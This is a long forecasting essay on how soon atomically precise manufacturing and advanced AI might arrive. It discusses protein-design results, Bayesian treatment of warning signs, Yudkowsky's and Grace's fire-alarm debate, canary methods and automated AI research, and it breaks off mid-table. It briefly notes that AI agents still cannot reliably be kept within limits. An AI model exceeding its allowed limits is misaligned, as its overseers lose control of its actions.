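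Enzymes are a harder test than binders and closer to what the soft path needs, because they have to hold molecules in the right arrangement for a reaction. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* presents Riff-Diff, a method that designed working enzymes for two kinds of reaction without rounds of testing and redesign. In one case the researchers had to screen only 35 sequences. The best designs rivalled enzymes that others had improved through several rounds of directed evolution. However, the computer's ranking of the designs had almost no correlation with their actual activity, so although AI had made the list of candidates much shorter, researchers still had to make and test every one.

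Success also depends on using the right specialised tool. *Scaffold-Lab* tested four general design methods on the active site of a retro-aldolase, an enzyme that Riff-Diff had redesigned successfully, and the standard versions of all four found no solutions. Newer tools are improving quickly. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* reports that the latest version of RFdiffusion beat its predecessor on 37 of 41 active sites, although the comparison used a structure-prediction program to evaluate the designs.

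### The distance from positional assembly

A nanofactory needs parts that move in a controlled order, and progress on this is much less advanced. In *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues (2026) describe an artificial protein motor, which they say researchers had long tried and failed to build. Their protein, Tumbleweed, has three feet, each of which grips its own type of site on a strand of DNA, but only when a particular substance is present in the surrounding liquid. The researchers change the liquid in a fixed sequence to make one foot take hold and another let go, so that the protein moves along the DNA in steps of 16 nanometres.

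The researchers changed the liquid every seven seconds, which is about seven million times slower than the million operations per second in *Nanosystems*. The walker also falls off. Its two-footed grip had a half-life of at least 30 to 50 seconds, and at 50 seconds about 9% of walkers would let go during each seven-second interval. Tumbleweed relies on random thermal motion to bring each foot to its next site, and it doesn't assemble anything.

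AI played only a small part in building the protein walker. Nilsson and colleagues used AlphaFold2 to model its shape, but they built it mainly from proteins whose behaviour they already knew, because designing a coordinated motor from scratch is still difficult.

Getting proteins to form large structures is also unsolved. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £50 million on a programme in which eleven teams use proteins to make hollow optical fibres, filtering membranes and magnets without rare-earth elements, according to its *Universal Fabricators*. The programme's director, Jayapurna, writes in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* that AI has effectively solved protein folding, but nobody can yet program trillions of proteins to organise themselves into a useful material. Parts that drift together at random often get stuck in a wrong arrangement that is nearly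 as stable as the right one. Living cells use energy to correct such mistakes, and he hopes magnetic fields, light, sound and flowing liquid can guide artificial assembly in a similar way.

The programme's minimum targets show how early this work is. They include making more than a gram of material, or more than ten metres of fibre, per month, and succeeding in over 70% of ten independent runs. The programme has no target yet for the share of proteins that must end up in the right place, because Jayapurna isn't sure how best to measure it. Even complete success wouldn't be core APM, since the proteins would act mostly as templates for minerals to form around, with no machine guiding molecules into position.

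The hard path already has positional control. In May 2026 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, reported building carbon structures on silicon by pressing molecules into place so that they bonded at chosen sites. According to their paper, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), earlier experiments had shown single operations of this kind but not the controlled assembly of larger bonded structures. The result is a direct but partial answer to Smalley's doubt that pushing molecules together could produce the intended reaction. It is still a long way from a set of reactions that could build a gear, and the tool is a full-sized microscope.

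AI has contributed less here than to protein design. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) points out that researchers had automated thousands of atom-moving steps before deep learning became popular. Machine learning now helps mainly with preparing the microscope's tip, whose last few atoms strongly affect what it does. Most of that work uses scanning tunnelling microscopes, which sense an electric current. It is still unclear whether AI could choose the right tip for building with an atomic force microscope, which senses forces.

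Drexler accepts that the route from here "remains long", and he expects several more generations of materials and devices after protein engineering. But he thinks that design will be the bottleneck in each, and that AI will therefore set the pace. If he is right about the bottleneck, Snodin's 40% could easily be too low. The enzyme results suggest that the bottleneck is testing, because designing the candidates took much less effort than finding out which ones worked.

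### Experiments that have to wait for each other

AI companies may automate their own research well before AI can automate chemistry research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some participants found it obvious that AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought each new field would need costly data collection and adaptation.

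One of their disagreements was about sample efficiency, which is how well an AI system can learn a new task from limited data. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. Nobody has a comparable collection of attempts to place molecules by machine. Even for enzymes, *Beyond Sequence Optimization in Enzyme Engineering* notes that researchers measure final activity more often than how long a catalyst lasts or how it moves between shapes. Someone designing a machine part would need data on both durability and changes of shape.

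The other was serial experimentation. In many fields even the best experts can't reason their way to a solution, and have to learn from one experiment before they can design the next. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the experiments. Suppose that some stage on the way to APM needs 200 rounds, each with a week of design and analysis and three weeks of making and testing:

| What AI changes | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
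|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 4 weeks | 15 years |
| Design and analysis become instant | 200 | 3 weeks | 11.5 years |
| Better predictions also halve the number of rounds | 100 | 3 weeks | 5.8 years |
| An automated laboratory also cuts each test to 3 days | 100 | 3 days | 10 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show why unlimited intelligence might save only a quarter of the time if it just speeds up the thinking. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues discuss it as a possible limit on automated AI research. Much larger savings come from needing fewer experiments and doing each one faster.

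Simulation could reduce the number of experiments needed. Drexler says that existing software can easily model molecular machinery that guides reactive molecules together. His claim is more convincing for the movement of stiff parts than for the reactions, because predicting whether a bond will form requires quantum calculations that take much more computing as the number of atoms grows. AI can learn to approximate those calculations with little computing, but only if it has reliable examples to train on. One critic of Snodin's estimate thought that simulations were too computationally demanding and inaccurate for people to work on many of the steps at once. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without AI below one in 10,000.

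Automated laboratories could speed up each experiment. Toner and colleagues mention the "self-driving labs" that are starting to appear in materials science, but say it isn't yet clear how well automated data collection will work in different fields. People also have to design, build and maintain the equipment these laboratories need. In late 2026 ARIA was still looking for partners to measure what its teams produce and to supply them with rigs for testing membranes.

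Forty years ago, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* argued that the need for experiments would slow AI engineers down, "but not so much as one might expect". Today's engineers have to test a new alloy because nobody can predict where tiny cracks will form. Assemblers would make every part exactly as specified, so designers could mostly rely on calculation. Assemblers could also build new apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. This is a good argument about what happens once the first assemblers exist, but it applies much less to building them, because the soft path begins with floppy proteins in water, which are at least as hard to predict as alloys.

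If AI needs a lot of new data or trial and error, Toner and colleagues expect a lag between automation inside AI companies and large effects elsewhere. For nanotechnology, that lag would use up some of the years before 2040. Snodin's 40% seems reasonable for AI that arrives by about 2030 and can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. For AI that arrives in the late 2030s, 10% or less looks more realistic. If AI compressed the work into a few years, people would have less warning.

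### Nanotechnology as a source of computing power

Drexler's 1981 paper mentioned "great advances in computational devices" as a possible result of molecular machinery. According to Open Philanthropy, the logic gates he later proposed in *Nanosystems* would each occupy about 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres, the volume of a cube about two nanometres wide. A cubic centimetre could hold about 10²⁰ of them if wiring and cooling took up no space.

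Cheaper computing would bring AI forward in any forecast that depends on how much computation a developer can afford. If APM made computing a thousand times cheaper, the computation a dollar buys would double about ten times, which would otherwise take about 25 years at the rate of hardware progress Cotra assumed. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also described a route to AI that needs no theory of intelligence. Engineers would use molecular machines to study the brain cell by cell, then copy its structure in much faster hardware. He imagined a device the size of a coffee mug that drew fifteen megawatts and did a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds.

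At the time, he was more confident about assemblers than about AI. He thought engineers could already foresee how to build assemblers through protein design, while genuine AI would need new science and was therefore "beyond firm projection". He expected progress in each to help the other. Automated design would speed up molecular technology, and assembler-built computers would then speed up automated design.

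So far, AI has begun to help nanotechnology by designing proteins, but it has reached its present abilities on chips made by conventional methods, and no nanoscale factory exists to make chips of any kind. For nanotechnology to speed up AI decisively, somebody would have to develop it and use it to mass-produce computers before AI became transformative on ordinary hardware. That could still happen if AI progress stalled for decades. More modest nanotechnology might also improve conventional chips, and Snodin expected better computers to be one of its earlier effects.

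An article from the Foresight Institute, written around 2009, guessed that "real AI" was about a decade away and "real nanotech" a decade after that. The guess for AI was too early on most definitions, and the guess for nanotechnology was for about 2029, but the order now looks right. Drexler has come to a similar view, writing that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He says readers can mostly set his nanotechnology aside when planning for AI, because robotics and automated research will have broadly similar effects without it.

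## What makes an observation an early warning sign

Forecasts for both technologies cover such a wide range of dates that a planner will want to know what might narrow it. People have offered all sorts of events as warning signs, from a computer winning at chess to a new way of folding DNA. An observation is useful as an early warning if it has three properties:

- It is much more likely if the technology is near than if it isn't.
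- It comes early enough for people to do something about it.
- The people who would have to act will accept it as a sign.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that atomic bombs worked, so it had the first and third properties. But it was no use as an early warning because the bomb had already arrived.

### How far a sign should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the technology is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if the technology isn't near. "Near" has to mean something definite, such as arriving within ten years. Bayes' rule then gives the new forecast:

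odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a technology is near, which is odds of 1 to 19. You also think a certain sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the technology is near and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If the sign appears, the odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

Even if you see the sign, the technology is still probably not near, because it was so unlikely to begin with, though it's easy to mistake the 80% for the answer. The absence of the sign is also evidence, though easily forgotten. If you look for the sign properly and don't find it, the ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or a quarter, and your estimate should fall from 5% to 1.3%.

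Another sign with a ratio of 4 would raise the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of 46%, but only if the two signs are independent once we know whether the technology is near. If one new AI model passes two tests because of the same improvement, the second result adds very little evidence.

The two percentages are hard to estimate because nobody has seen AGI or APM arrive. Disagreements about them matter. Someone who expects to see the sign in 60% of the worlds where the technology isn't near, instead of 20%, gets a ratio of 1.33 and a new estimate of only 6.6%. People tend to revise this second percentage afterwards. When a machine does something impressive, a sceptic can say that the task was easier than anyone thought, and an enthusiast can say that it was hard all along. Writing both percentages down in advance makes this harder.

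### When a sign is strong enough to act on

A planner doesn't need to be sure that the technology is near. Suppose preparing for it costs *C*, and preparation would avoid a loss of *L* if the technology is near but achieve nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that it is near, preparing saves *p* × *L* on average, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If preparing costs $1 billion and would avoid a loss of $10 billion, it is worthwhile when the probability that the technology is near exceeds 10%. At 5%, preparing would save an average of $0.5 billion, which is less than it costs. After the sign raises the estimate to 17%, preparing would save an average of about $1.7 billion, so it becomes worthwhile even though the technology is still unlikely to be near.

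A sign isn't worth waiting for if it can't move the estimate across the threshold. For example, if the avoidable loss were $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%. The estimate would be above 1% whether or not the sign appeared, so the planner should prepare at once.

### False alarms and misses

The table compares four policies across 1,000 hypothetical cases like the $10 billion one, in 50 of which the technology is near. One of the policies relies on a stricter sign, which appears in 40% of the cases where the technology is near and 4% of the others.

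| Policy | Prepared when it was near | False alarms | Misses | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 0 | 50 | $0 |
| Always prepare | 50 | 950 | 0 | −$500 billion |
| Prepare after the original sign | 40 | 190 | 10 | $170 billion |
| Prepare after the stricter sign | 20 | 38 | 30 | $142 billion |

Relying on the original sign is the best policy, even though more than four out of five of its alarms are false. The stricter sign has a likelihood ratio of 10, compared with 4 for the original, but it does slightly worse because it misses more than half of the cases that matter.

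Cremer and Whittlestone take a similar view of AI. They would rather monitor some signs that turn out to mean nothing than miss a major change, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as a sign. Their reasoning works well for monitoring, which takes few resources. Halting a whole line of research sacrifices much more, so it should require a higher probability that a major change is coming. A sensible plan might start with modest measures and add more demanding ones as the evidence builds.

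The table also leaves out the effect of false alarms on whether people listen to later warnings. If a university empties a hall of residence every time somebody burns toast, the students will leave more slowly each time. The stricter sign could be the better choice if repeated false alarms would make people ignore the real one.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the economy does, from lagging ones, which change at the same time or later. Building permits are a leading indicator, because people apply for them before they build. Unemployment usually lags, and often keeps rising after a recession ends.

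Many of the statistics that would prove AI to be transformative are lagging indicators. National productivity can't jump until companies have bought the technology and reorganised their work around it. The price of manufactured goods would be a lagging indicator for APM. Research spending is a leading indicator for both, but it is much less reliable because people also fund projects that fail.

Lead time affects the decision rule by changing how much loss preparation can avoid. If a sign comes so late that preparation can avoid only $4 billion of the $10 billion, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and a 17% probability no longer justifies spending $1 billion. So a late sign has to be stronger than an early one to justify the same action.

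### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to people who wanted to leave work on AI safety until AGI was visibly closer. He accepted that there might be early signs of AGI, but expected all of them to be open to dispute until somebody had a working AGI.

Yudkowsky's analogy comes from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. According to a textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes, compared with 12% of the groups of three. Only three of the eight groups ever reported it, although the smoke filled the room. Yudkowsky adds that when a student sat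 with two actors who pretended not to care, 10% reported the smoke.

If each member of a group had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, which is what we would expect if each person's chance had fallen to about 14%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

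The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm ends this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is (it has a higher likelihood ratio), but people are readier to accept the alarm. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

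Yudkowsky gives several reasons why there will be no fire alarm for AGI. One is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. If experts are equally likely to say "I don't see how to do this" in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement is not evidence for either.

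One reader of the essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, you should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before you get it. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, as in Davidson's simplest model, there would be no warning either.

Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most observers know less. Tools also improve, so researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels this year will tend to overestimate it. In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

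Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel, whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. He got two hesitant answers: a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score on the schemas was then 50% or 60%, and within a few months a new method had reportedly reached about 70%. He objected that people who can rule out AGI for decades ought to find two-year predictions easy.

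He also describes a selection effect. We often misjudge how hard a task is for a machine, and the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously. But he pointed out that we would need to watch a thousand Earths to know whether a machine winning at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. The two percentages in the likelihood ratio are hard to find for the same reason.

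Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work now. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we wouldn't wait until they were closer to think about it. In this case, the possible loss is so great that the threshold for starting work has already been crossed.

Nine years later, his main prediction has held up well. He imagined sceptics in the final years pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now hold conversations that many people find sensible, and one reader of the essay asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted as AGI. Researchers still disagree about whether AGI already exists.

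He was less accurate in expecting forecasts to stay about as murky until very near the end. Nobody had measured time horizons in 2017. These measurements don't settle when AGI will arrive, but people can use them to make predictions for the next year or two and check the results, which the members of his panel could hardly do.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but she doubted that fire alarms solve this. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay first. She isn't sure how well supported that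 explanation for the deaths is.

Grace thinks alarms work in several ways, most of which have little to do with common knowledge. They wake people who are asleep and make a noise that is unpleasant to stay near. They also give a nervous person something to point to other than their own judgement. In a school or office, they mean that somebody in authority has ordered everyone out. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had made a related point, that people react to alarms because schools have drilled them to since childhood.

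Grace argues that people usually respond to danger as concern gradually builds. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look. In the case of the ozone layer, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that certain chemicals were damaging it, and several countries banned some uses of them. The report came about because a few people were already worried. Similarly, a few biologists' concern about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists disagreed with them until the end. Grace knows of no single moment in either case when everyone agreed.

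She also questions what the smoke experiment shows. Students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They didn't say they had been afraid of looking silly. There was no real fire, so perhaps the groups were right to be calm and the people on their own were too nervous.

### Testing the analogy

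Later research on bystanders limits what we can conclude from the smoke-filled room experiment. The CNM chapter describes a 2011 analysis of more than 105 studies, which confirmed that people help less when others are present but found a smaller effect when the need for help was obvious. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the same analysis found that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse. Street cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded someone intervening in just over 90% of incidents of public aggression (reviewed in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology*).

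That 90% counts incidents in which at least one person stepped in, so it can be reached even when each bystander is unlikely to act. With ten bystanders, each would need only a 21% chance of acting. A street fight is also much easier to interpret than a new AI model or a paper on protein motors, so the smoke-filled room is probably still the better comparison for ambiguous signs.

But the students had only a few minutes, whereas people have argued about AI and nanotechnology for decades. That is long enough for the gradual build-up Grace describes to have an effect, as it did in Yudkowsky's own example of the atomic bomb. In August 1939, the same year Fermi was so doubtful, Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The evidence was ambiguous and leading physicists disagreed, but it was enough to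 start a government programme six years before Hiroshima.

The Wright and Fermi stories, like Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, are famous because the forecasts were so wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a breakthrough surprises the people who make it.

So Yudkowsky seems right that we shouldn't wait for a sign everyone accepts, and Grace seems right that people can act without one. The length of the gradual build-up matters more. In 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report, governments agreed an international treaty to protect the ozone layer. A similar delay might be tolerable for a technology that gives twenty years' warning, but not for one that gives only two years.

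Grace's most practical point is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should do when they ring. Writing such a rule long before an emergency isn't embarrassing, and people who follow it later don't have to admit they're afraid. Yudkowsky complained that nobody who wanted to wait for an alarm had said what it would be, how much time it would leave, or which work should wait until then. A government or company could build an alarm, at least for itself, by answering those questions and committing to the answers.

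### The Collingridge dilemma

Any plan to act on early warning signs faces the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when its effects are least known. By the time people know the effects, companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

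We can express the dilemma with the decision rule. Suppose again that preparing costs $1 billion. As a technology advances, the probability that it is near goes up, but the loss that people can still avoid goes down. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Probability that it is near | Avoidable loss | Threshold | Worth preparing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a theory | 5% | $15 billion | 7% | No |
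| First good sign | 17% | $10 billion | 10% | Yes |
| Working prototype | 60% | $1.5 billion | 67% | No |
| On sale | 100% | $0.5 billion | 200% | No |

Preparation is worthwhile only in the second row. Holding back at the start is reasonable, but a planner who waits for the certainty of a prototype will find that preparing is no longer worthwhile. If the losses were ten times as large, preparing would be worthwhile at every stage, and it would be best to begin while the technology was still only a theory. The dilemma is therefore worst for moderate risks, where the planner needs a sign before acting.

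Cremer and Whittlestone want governments to concentrate on uses of AI that are close enough to influence but haven't yet had their main effects. Their method is meant to find signs that belong in the second row.

### How to choose a canary

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. For Cremer and Whittlestone, a canary is a milestone that opens the way to many others. Their method for finding canaries has three steps.

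1. **Collect milestones from experts.** The organisers should ask people about what they know at first hand. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of today's methods, and a psychologist can describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone, namely overcoming it.
2. **Map how the milestones depend on each other.** The experts draw a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They discuss their disagreements, and vote if they can't settle them.
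3. **Pick out the canaries.** These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block an important later milestone because there is no way round them.

Which experts to consult depends on the event. To find early signs of election manipulation, for example, the organisers might interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. If they say that voters soon notice they are chatting with a bot, language specialists could identify the abilities a more convincing bot would need.

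Suppose we want early warning of a robot that can run a restaurant kitchen alone, and experts name eight milestones.

| Milestone | What it directly unlocks | Later steps that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling grip by touch | Chopping, cracking eggs, arranging food on plates | 6 |
| Judging when food is cooked | Frying without supervision | 4 |
| Chopping, cracking eggs, arranging food and frying (four milestones) | Cooking one whole dish | 3 each |
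| Cooking one whole dish | Cooking several dishes at once | 2 |
| Cooking several dishes at once | Running the kitchen | 1 |

Controlling grip by touch is a canary because it leads directly to three later milestones and, counting indirect links, to six in all. Cooking one whole dish is a canary because every earlier milestone leads to the robot kitchen only through it.

If each arrow takes two years, grip control comes at least eight years before the robot kitchen, while cooking a whole dish gives only four years' warning. The earlier sign is also less certain. If it takes another five years to work out how to judge when food is cooked, the robot kitchen will be at least thirteen years away, even if robots master grip tomorrow. A planner might respond to grip control by paying somebody to watch the field, and to the cooking of a whole dish by starting to retrain cooks.

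A canary can mislead in two ways. Engineers may reach the milestone by a shortcut that doesn't help with the later steps. For example, a gripper that handles only eggs and carrots in standard trays might pass a test of grip without giving robots a general sense of touch. That would be a false alarm, as Deep Blue was for people who had expected chess to require general intelligence. Engineers may also bypass the milestone. If suppliers start sending ingredients in sealed pods that a machine can heat and empty, robot kitchens could open without anyone having solved the problem of grip, and people watching for that milestone would get no warning.

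### What the method can't promise

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that poorly understood milestones may turn out to consist of several smaller ones, and that later research may add arrows that turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. They expect maps of a distant and vague event, such as high-level machine intelligence, to be less reliable than maps of a specific use of AI. Their example map of high-level machine intelligence uses interviews with 25 experts from an earlier study by Cremer, but they drew the arrows themselves and call the result far from definitive. Its canaries, which include a flexible memory, are therefore best regarded as examples.

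A wrong map could waste money or draw attention away from more important work. Cremer and Whittlestone still prefer an imperfect map to none, because the realistic alternative is that officials rely on individual scholars' private guesses. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes a group's map will be better than those guesses. They say the only way to find out is to try the method and track its predictions.

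The method also assumes that some time will pass between the canary and the event. In the robot kitchen example, the eight years of warning depended entirely on assuming that each arrow takes two years. If AI were doing the research and each step took two weeks, the same map would give eight weeks of warning. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum reply to an earlier proposal for AI canaries, says that if there isn't ample time between the canaries' collapse and AGI, we should start to worry much sooner. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that future maps include estimates of how long each step will take.

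Even a good canary is of little use unless people accept it as a warning. Cremer and Whittlestone propose using each one to prompt public debate, through citizens' juries and similar meetings, about whether and how people want the technology. People who have discussed in advance what a milestone would mean may find it harder to dismiss when it arrives.

### The danger of publishing the map

A map of milestones is also useful to anyone who wants to build the technology, because the best canaries are milestones that unlock many others, and a developer should work on those first. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method might speed up AI by improving the field's research plans. They think the method should be used with caution, but that the benefits of giving society time to prepare are likely to outweigh this risk.

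Snodin raises the same danger for nanotechnology. Someone who maps the technical routes to forecast its arrival may produce a useful plan for people who want it sooner. The danger is probably greater than for AI. Thousands of well-funded AI researchers already have ideas about what to try next, so one more map would change little. In 2022 Snodin guessed that only $10 million to $100 million a year went to work fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology, so a good map could make much more difference. The *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* has been public since 2007 without causing a rush, which suggests a map alone isn't enough, though a better one might attract more money.

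Snodin suggests that funders could ask researchers not to share their findings outside a trusted circle without approval from particular people. But he also says that publishing has advantages, and that it often helps to exchange ideas with people who want to speed the technology up. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, and it weakens the third property, because the public and most officials can't recognise a sign they have never heard of.

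Some signs reveal much less about how to build the technology. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. A sudden stop in publications, unusual hiring or large orders for specialised equipment can suggest that a project is under way without showing anyone what to do next. But a developer who reads a published list of such signs can learn what to hide, and could, for instance, keep publishing minor papers to conceal the project.

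## Warning signs of advanced AI

Some researchers named warning signs of advanced AI before chatbots became popular, so we can now check how useful those signs were. In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four such signs, or "canaries", in a magazine article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces along with a critic's objections. A year later, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested three more to illustrate their method. By 2026 most attention had moved to how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI itself.

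### Seven canaries and what became of them

Etzioni didn't count victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem for the machine. He also rejected the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by conversing with both. He thought that a computer able to pass would already have human-level intelligence, and he wanted signs that came earlier:

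- AI that works out for itself what it needs to learn, and how
- cars that drive themselves as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues
- AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni's warning sign for conversation has now appeared. He told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer, but any leading chatbot now can. Some AI systems already showed signs of this ability when he wrote. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 some language models had scored over 90% on puzzles of this kind. Etzioni had tested a popular product instead of the best research system.

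GPT-4.5 also passed a version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 couldn't do most jobs, although by Etzioni's reasoning passing the test meant that human-level AI had arrived. A longer test with expert judges would be harder, but the result suggests that he had the milestones in the wrong order.

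Driving and medicine are harder to judge. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, and the company's own studies report far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars stay within areas that Waymo has prepared for, whereas a human can drive almost anywhere. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Google researchers reported that their system diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than primary-care doctors did, but the consultations were by text, so the system couldn't examine anyone.

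Etzioni's remaining warning sign, AI that sets its own learning problems, has not yet appeared. He gave the example of a learner driver who decides to get better at parallel parking, notices which attempts went wrong and uses the instructor's advice. AI now does parts of this. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading AI company who used AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, but the employee, not the AI, decided that the models needed them.

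One canary from Cremer and Whittlestone's example map of high-level machine intelligence is the ability to form separate, abstract representations and bind them together correctly, for example to remember that Anna has the key and Ben has the map. This is hard to check because it concerns a system's internal workings. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models have an internal way of tagging which attribute belongs to which person. It is less clear whether the models' representations are as cleanly separated as Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind. Cremer and Whittlestone expected this ability to make grammar and mathematical reasoning possible. AI now has a good command of both, so the canary gave no usable warning of either.

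The second is flexible memory, which they expected to let AI learn continually. According to Toner and colleagues, AI systems at the start of 2026 still could not accumulate skills over time as people do. Developers have worked around this by letting models read very long documents and keep written notes.

The third is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Language models get these concepts from text, where people often discuss intentions. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of puzzles about false beliefs, about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such puzzles could make an earlier model fail, so the early successes may have depended partly on familiar wording.

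| Canary | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Substantive conversation | Met |
| Human-level driving | Met in some areas, not everywhere |
| AI doctor | Partly met, for consultations by text |
| Setting its own learning problems | Not met |
| Binding and separating representations | Can't be judged directly, but the abilities it should unlock have arrived |
| Flexible memory | Not met; developers have found substitutes |
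| Using unobservable concepts | Probably met in text |

AI has become much more capable without flexible memory, so anyone who waited for that warning sign before taking AI seriously would still be waiting. Flexible memory may still be necessary for the last steps towards advanced AI, and Toner and colleagues list something very similar among the likely requirements for highly automated AI research.

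Etzioni also claimed that once a canary collapsed, there would be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic replied that human-level AI would be close by then, while preparing for it could take many years. The critic compared the plan to cutting the disease control budget until an epidemic begins. The conversation canary had collapsed by the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly four years later the leading companies still couldn't reliably keep their AI agents within limits.

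### Four ways that automated research could go

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI. Automating it is a more important milestone than automating accountancy, for example, because better AI could then help build even better AI. That could shorten the warning time given by every other sign. Toner and colleagues add that a company could speed up its AI R&D enormously in secret, with few visible effects until it used the resulting systems.

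Participants at their 2025 workshop often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Toner and colleagues describe four models.

In the **explosion** model, AI does a growing share of the research. At first this makes research perhaps 20% more productive, but the gains compound until it is ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as productive as it would be without AI.

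The **fizzle** model begins the same way, but each round of research improves AI too little to sustain the acceleration. AI may end up doing nearly all the research and still stop getting much better.

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether researchers' productivity grows faster than the amount of research each advance requires. Suppose AI's ability takes a year to double, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last because the easy ideas run out. If each doubling also makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, the next one takes 2/2.5, or 0.8, times as long. If it makes them only 1.6 times as productive, the next one takes 1.25 times as long.

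| | Explosion (0.8) | Fizzle (1.25) |
|---|---|---|
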